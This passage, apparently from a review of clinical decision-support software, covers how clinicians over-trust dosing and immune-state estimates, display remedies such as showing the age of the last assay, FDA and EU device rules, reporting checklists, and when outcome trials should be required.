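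A clinician who finds the software reliable may order fewer blood tests, so the software makes more of its estimates without recent data. Those estimates may become less accurate, but with fewer tests to reveal the errors, the clinician may keep trusting the software and ordering fewer tests. If clinicians still test patients whose estimates look strange, they will mostly find errors in those patients and miss the patients whose estimates look normal but are wrong.

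Software could also increase testing, because it can interpret samples taken at odd times that would previously have been useless. Fewer tests are an advantage when the model is good, since blood tests cost money and take blood from sick patients. DOLPHIN and the Leuven trial cannot show which effect is stronger, because DOLPHIN scheduled its assays and the Leuven trial measures tacrolimus daily. A trial could settle this by randomising wards to see the estimates or not, leaving clinicians free to order assays, and storing extra scheduled samples whose results nobody on the ward sees.

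Clinicians have no assay for immune activity that an inferred value could replace, but they may skip other useful tests. A clinician who believes the inferred curve explains a rising CRP may not send the cultures that would reveal a bacterial pneumonia.

### What users of dosing software report

Clinicians who use dosing software generally trust it. *Awareness, use, attitudes, and implementation challenges of Bayesian dose prediction software* (Alghanem, Downes and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 190 clinicians, about three-quarters of them pharmacists and two-thirds from North America. Of the 157 who had heard of such software, 102 used it, nearly all of them for vancomycin and only 11 for tacrolimus. The most common obstacle was the licence price, which 65% of those who had heard of the software called prohibitive.

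Among users, 92% said they understood how the software arrived at its recommendations and 83% were confident in them. Yet 49% of those who had heard of the software thought using it required specialist training, and only 32% were worried about the consequences of mistakes in entering data or interpreting drug levels, even though a wrongly recorded sampling time can cause a serious dosing error.

The survey went to organisations with about 5,600 members, of whom 234 responded, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. The answers are also a poor guide to behaviour. Nagendran and colleagues found that doctors' opinions of explanations did not predict the doses they chose, and a survey cannot test whether users who feel they understand the software would notice a wrong dose.

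### Why doctors in Leuven accepted almost every dose

In the Leuven trial, doctors followed more than 99% of the software's tacrolimus doses, whereas doctors in the sepsis simulation would have stopped 29% of safe advice.

Doctors accepted the doses partly because they were good, but the screen also made accepting them easy because they were already filled in. UZ Leuven describes the system as running without human intervention, which suggests that the doctor's approval was not meant to contribute much.

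The acceptance rate cannot show whether doctors were checking. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 recommended doses are wrong. If doctors check carefully and stop 8 of them, their acceptance rate is 99.2%. If they approve every dose without reading it, the rate is 100%. Both could be reported as "over 99%", but 2 patients receive a wrong dose in the first case and 10 in the second.

Other data could tell these possibilities apart:

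- **Reviews of accepted doses.** A pharmacist who does not know what the doctor decided could review a random sample, along with every rejected dose. Careful doctors would reject mostly bad doses and accept few of them.
- **Planted errors.** In a simulated version of the prescribing screen, researchers could insert wrong doses, such as one that ignores a new antifungal drug. If doctors caught 80% of 60 planted errors, the 95% interval would be about 70% to 90%.
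- **Doses chosen in advance.** For some patients, doctors could write down their own dose before seeing the software's. Large disagreements that vanish as soon as the recommendation appears would suggest deference, though deferring to a better dose is sensible.

The hospital could also record how long doctors spend on each prescription and whether they open the patient's blood results. These data are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because an experienced doctor may need only a few seconds to see that a dose is reasonable.

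Doctors who approve the software's output without questioning it do little harm while the software works and a daily assay corrects its mistakes. This habit becomes dangerous when something unusual happens that only the doctor could notice, such as a mislabelled blood sample.

### Displays and routines that could help

The experiments give little reason to expect that marking a value as "estimated" will help much on its own, although it is the easiest remedy. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' study knew that an AI had produced the classification and still followed it. Festor and colleagues told their doctors that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients, and those doctors were much more sceptical. But the two studies differed in so many other ways that the warning may not have caused the scepticism.

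Showing an interval next to the estimate tells the clinician how precise the estimate is meant to be, which helps only if the interval has good coverage. Nagendran and colleagues, who showed doses without ranges, suggest that doctors might follow an AI more closely if it displayed its certainty, but this would be a benefit only if they did so when the AI was right.

Clinicians may also base a decision on the wrong probability. In *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems*, a study of AI dosing for vancomycin, one interviewee would not change a dose unless there was a 95% chance of overdosing. The hypothetical vancomycin patient with a drug level of 30 had a 73% chance of being above the target range, so the interviewee would have left the dose alone. But lowering the dose would have raised the patient's chance of being in the range from 27% to 74%.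 Displaying those two figures side by side would make the choice much clearer than displaying an interval.

The age of the last assay matters because a patient's clearance can change. Suppose that this patient's clearance drifts at random from day to day, with a log-spread of 0.15 per day (an invented figure), after the dose has come down to 1,500 milligrams:

| Days since the last assay | Estimated exposure | 95% interval | Chance of being in the target range |
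|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 350 to 710 | 74% |
| 2 | 500 | 290 to 860 | 53% |
| 4 | 500 | 250 to 990 | 44% |

The estimate looks equally reassuring every day, although by day 4 the patient is more likely to be outside the range than in it. Software that assumes constant clearance would not widen the interval either. Displaying "last assay 4 days ago" would warn the clinician in both cases and would be easy to add. It is a sensible default even without a trial, though clinicians may soon stop noticing it.

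Software can also withhold estimates for patients unlike those in its validation studies. The review *From model failure to system harm* mentions a strategy that reduces automation bias by withholding some recommendations. For tacrolimus, the software could show no estimate for patients on azole antifungals unless the model has been validated in them. Clinicians would then lose the software's help with the patients who are hardest to dose. Such rules also work only if the record contains the reason for withholding, so they would miss an undiagnosed infection.

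Scheduled assays have the strongest justification because they supply new information about the patient and do not depend on a doctor becoming suspicious. They need not be frequent. Suppose software shows 800 patients as on target, but 200 of them are not. If clinicians test only patients with worrying estimates, they will find none of the 200. Testing 80 of the 800 at random would find about 20 who are off target, enough to put the error rate between roughly 16% and 34%. The hospital would then know it had a problem, but would need wider testing to find the other 180 or so affected patients.

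## What regulators and reporting standards require

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a rule specifically for software that infers unmeasured physiological states, so manufacturers must meet the general rules for medical software before they can sell it.

### One estimate, two uses

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including some software. Its 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, covers models built from scientific equations and is not legally binding. Under it, developers first state the question the model helps to answer. They then describe the context of use, meaning what the model contributes and what other information the decision will rest on. They use both to grade the model risk, which is the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision and harms someone.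 Higher risk calls for stronger evidence.

Model risk combines model influence and decision consequence. Influence is how much weight the model's output carries compared with other information, and decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do and how likely that harm is. In a 2024 webinar, the FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained that influence is low if clinicians weigh the output alongside other sources, and high if the output alone determines the therapy.

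Suppose a company wanted to sell the COVID-19 model's forecast of immune activity for use in patients on ventilators. The framework might grade two uses of the same curve as follows:

| | Background information | Sole basis for withholding the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should this patient receive dexamethasone? | Should this patient receive dexamethasone? |
| Context of use | The clinician sees the curve alongside guidelines, cultures and other tests | The patient gets no dexamethasone if the model predicts that immune activity will fall |
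| Influence | Low | High |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | Medium | High |

The decision consequence is the same in both columns because it depends only on the question. Wrongly withholding a drug that reduces deaths can kill the patient, whatever led to the mistake.

The FDA's *Workflow for Assessing the Credibility of Patient-Specific Modeling in Medical Device Software* (2024), an example for developers to adapt, shows what stronger evidence could mean. One of its scales grades how closely the quantity tested matches the quantity clinicians will use. The lowest grade is for quantities that are not closely related, the middle grade for closely related ones and the top grade for identical ones. If the risk is medium, a developer could aim for the middle grade, perhaps by comparing "immune activity" with an interferon assay. If the risk is high, the developer should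 aim for the top grade, but this is impossible for a state with no agreed assay. The existing tests of the COVID-19 model scored routine readings such as CRP, so they would probably get the lowest grade for either use. Checking a forecast of a vancomycin level against a vancomycin assay gets the top grade.

On another scale, developers get a lower grade if they calculate uncertainty for an output other than the one the tool displays. If a tool displays a curve of immune activity, its developers would therefore get little credit for good error bars on its prediction of tomorrow's CRP.

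The workflow also assumes that the output is an established clinical parameter or has a demonstrated association with one. "Immune activity" is not an established parameter. An association with CRP or organ failure might meet the second condition, but it would not show that the estimate can guide treatment.

The FDA sets no general threshold for how credible a model must be. Pathmanathan's slides (2024) list the level of credibility needed as outside the scope of the agency's guidance and recommend presenting the plan to the FDA before collecting the evidence.

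Hybrid models are harder to fit into this framework because it covers only their scientific equations. FDA staff recommended separating the equations from the machine learning as far as possible and assessing each part under the relevant guidance. That works for the tacrolimus models, whose pharmacology equation has well-understood inputs and a measurable output. In the COVID-19 model, a neural network connects the immune variable to every recorded reading, so nobody can test the immune equation against routine data without also testing the network. Guidance on the machine-learning part is unfinished, though the FDA intends to finalise its advice on AI-enabled devices over the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

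A more serious weakness is that a developer can lower the model risk by describing the output as background information, though clinicians may give it far more weight. Researchers could measure its influence by giving doctors the same cases with and without the curve. If 90% prescribed dexamethasone without the curve and 60% with it, the curve would be strongly influencing treatment decisions, even if the developer had described it as background information.

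### Checks that a digital twin needs more than once

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gave a similar account of model testing in *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024). The report divides testing into verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, which digital-twin studies in healthcare rarely mention.

Verification is meant to catch errors in solving the equations, which can be sizable. Suppose dexamethasone leaves the plasma at a rate of 0.2 per hour. The exact solution has 36.8% of the drug remaining after five hours. A simple program that updates the level once an hour multiplies it by 0.8 five times and gets 32.8%, which is 11% too low. Updating every half hour cuts the error to 5%. Developers can shorten the step until the answer stops changing, which requires no patient data.

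Validation is still necessary, because a perfectly solved equation gives the wrong plasma level if the patient's failing liver clears the drug at half the assumed rate, and only an assay would reveal the error. Uncertainty quantification has to allow for noisy measurements, unknown coefficients and wrong equations. The uncertainty from wrong equations is the hardest to estimate, because a model's error bars are usually calculated as if its equations were right.

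The National Academies call for these checks to continue throughout a digital twin's life, because the patient, the data, the model and the decision can all change. For example, retraining the COVID-19 model can rescale its whole immune activity curve, so a threshold that researchers validated on one version could easily be wrong for the next.

### When software counts as a device

US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

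1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as individual test results.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The intensive-care version of the COVID-19 model would almost certainly be a device, even if it only provided background information, because it uses repeated monitor readings and the FDA treats even hourly heart rates as a pattern. It would probably also fail the fourth condition, because the FDA holds that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that time pressure makes overreliance worse.

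Several of the guidance's examples of devices estimate something that nobody has measured directly:

| What the software does | Why the FDA considers it a device |
|---|---|
| Estimates from a CT scan how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow to the heart | Analyses an image and gives a specific diagnostic output |
| Estimates the size of a heart attack from repeated troponin tests over 24 hours | Analyses a pattern and gives a specific diagnostic output |
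| Judges the risk of digoxin poisoning from symptoms and a blood level, and indicates the antidote | Gives a specific output for an urgent decision |

The clinician's inability to check the estimate is not one of these reasons. The fourth condition concerns the basis for a recommendation, which the FDA says the developer should explain by describing the inputs, method, data and validation results. A clinician could read all of that and still be unable to check whether the estimate is right for a particular patient.

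The guidance does not address some possible uses, such as transplant clinic software that might infer the "net state of immunosuppression" from occasional laboratory results and list options for the next visit. This software would use no continuous signals, and the decision would not be urgent. It could still fail the fourth condition, because the FDA expects recommendations to be based on information whose meaning the clinician can understand independently, and an unvalidated immune score hardly qualifies. But a developer might argue that a clear description of the score is enough.

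Dosing software is also hard to classify. One or two vancomycin levels are probably ordinary medical information, but a series of levels over a day might count as a pattern. A recommendation of exactly 1,500 milligrams looks like a specific treatment output, which fails the third condition. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, but 1,250 milligrams might be just as appropriate. For a patient with sepsis, the software is probably a device because the decision is urgent.

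Software regulated as a device does not always need an outcome trial. Many devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026. That guidance, written by an international group of regulators, covered three questions: whether the output has a valid link to the patient's condition, whether the software calculates it correctly and whether it achieves its purpose in the intended patients. The first question is the most important one for a curve of immune activity. The FDA's January decision-support guidance still refers readers to the international version.

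Many models never reach the market because hospitals build them for their own patients. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb has argued that Congress should create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. Gottlieb thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

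### European rules and the 2028 date

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation already applies to this software. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least in class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale. It moves up to class III, the highest, if the decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. A model that is the sole basis for withholding dexamethasone would be in class III. Class III devices generally need a clinical investigation, though the regulation allows exceptions and does not require a randomised trial. Hospitals that make software only for their own use face lighter requirements.

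The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if the device rules require an independent assessment, a condition that covers most AI used in treatment decisions. A neural network clearly counts as AI under the Act, but a dosing program that consists of a few fixed pharmacology equations may not.

An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The later date normally applies to medical devices, and is a year later than originally planned. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* notes that some medical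 devices may also fall into the stand-alone group. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is a likely case, because the Act lists emergency triage among its stand-alone uses.

From then on, manufacturers will have to meet requirements on data quality, risk management, accuracy, logging and human oversight, in addition to the device rules. Oversight includes helping users stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. This is useful, but the experiments on doctors suggest that awareness alone won't prevent overreliance. The Act does not specifically require manufacturers to compare a hidden state with an assay, although its accuracy requirement could give an assessor a reason to ask for that comparison.

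The arrangement may change again before 2028. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) wanted the AI requirements to apply only through the device rules and was disappointed when the amendment kept both sets of rules. A separate European Commission proposal, still pending when Taylor Wessing described it, would make the device rules the main framework.

### What researchers are asked to report

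Reporting standards are checklists for scientific papers. They help readers judge a study but set no minimum performance, so a paper about a useless model can still comply fully. The three most relevant here are TRIPOD+AI (2024), for studies that develop or test prediction models; DECIDE-AI (2022), for the first small studies of decision support in live use; and CONSORT-AI (2020), for randomised trials of AI.

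| Standard | Some of what it asks for |
|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | How researchers defined and measured the predicted outcome, how they handled missing data, and how well the model performed, including its calibration |
| DECIDE-AI | Who used the system, how often they departed from its advice and why, what errors occurred and whether the system changed during the study |
| CONSORT-AI | Which version ran, how staff handled poor input data, how the output contributed to decisions and what an analysis of errors found |

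None of the three includes an item on validating an intermediate hidden quantity separately from the final prediction. If a drug level is the declared outcome, researchers following TRIPOD+AI must report how they measured it and how well the predictions agreed with the measurements. If the declared outcome is the next day's CRP and immune activity is only an intermediate quantity, a paper can satisfy the checklist by reporting the errors for CRP, even if it also shows unvalidated curves of immune activity for individual patients.

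CONSORT-AI's item on error analysis comes closest to closing this gap. But in a trial of treatment guided by a model's estimate of immune activity, researchers could not identify a wrong estimate without an assay. They could report software failures and bad outcomes, neither of which shows whether the estimate was right.

Adding one item to the reporting standards would fix most of this. For every physiological quantity that clinicians will see, a paper would have to report the assay used to measure it, the number of patients tested, and the agreement between estimate and measurement. If there was no assay, the paper would have to say so, and readers would know to treat the estimate as an internal variable of the model.

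### Whether to require an outcome trial

These documents do not rule out approving dosing software based on assays alone. Whether assays are enough depends mainly on how much doctors already know about the drug level the software targets.

Blood glucose control in intensive care is a good argument for requiring outcome trials. Nurses can measure glucose within minutes, and a trial at a single Belgian hospital had found that keeping it close to normal reduced deaths. The much larger NICE-SUGAR trial (2009) then randomised 6,104 patients to tight or looser control. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the tightly controlled patients died, compared with 24.9% of the others. Dangerously low glucose was also far more common with tight control. Software that kept patients within the tight target would have passed any comparison with assays, but might have increased deaths.

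A trial also tests the parts of the process that an assay comparison leaves out, such as the late advice in DOLPHIN.

Supporters of assay evidence can point to generic drugs. Regulators normally approve a generic tablet without an outcome trial if it produces nearly the same blood levels as the original. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their exposures must usually lie between 80% and 125%, with tighter limits for some drugs, including tacrolimus. The original drug's trials already showed that this exposure helps patients, so repeating them would waste money and delay a cheaper treatment.

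The other difficulty with outcome trials is that they must be large. Suppose 10% of kidney recipients have a rejection episode whether software or a doctor chooses their tacrolimus dose. To have an 80% chance of showing that the software raises this rate by no more than 3 percentage points, researchers would need about 3,100 patients, more than ten times as many as in the Leuven trial. The company might replace the software before such a trial ended. If regulators insisted on one anyway, patients could meanwhile keep receiving doses chosen by doctors, which are often wrong.

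The comparison with generics works only if the software aims for an exposure that earlier research has already linked to better outcomes in similar patients. There is a reasonable case that tacrolimus software meets this condition if it keeps patients within a hospital's existing range, because drug levels that are too high or too low are known to cause harm. It would be proportionate for regulators to require assay evidence, a trial of drug levels like the one in Leuven, and continued monitoring of rejection and infections after approval. If the manufacturer also lowered the target range, it would need an outcome trial, because accurate dosing cannot show that the new range is safe.

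The claim is much weaker for ciprofloxacin in sepsis, because the target depends on an assumed value for the bacterium and the trials have not shown that reaching the target improves survival. A regulator could still allow a company to sell software that reports the estimated drug level, but should not let the company advertise better recovery without a trial that shows it.
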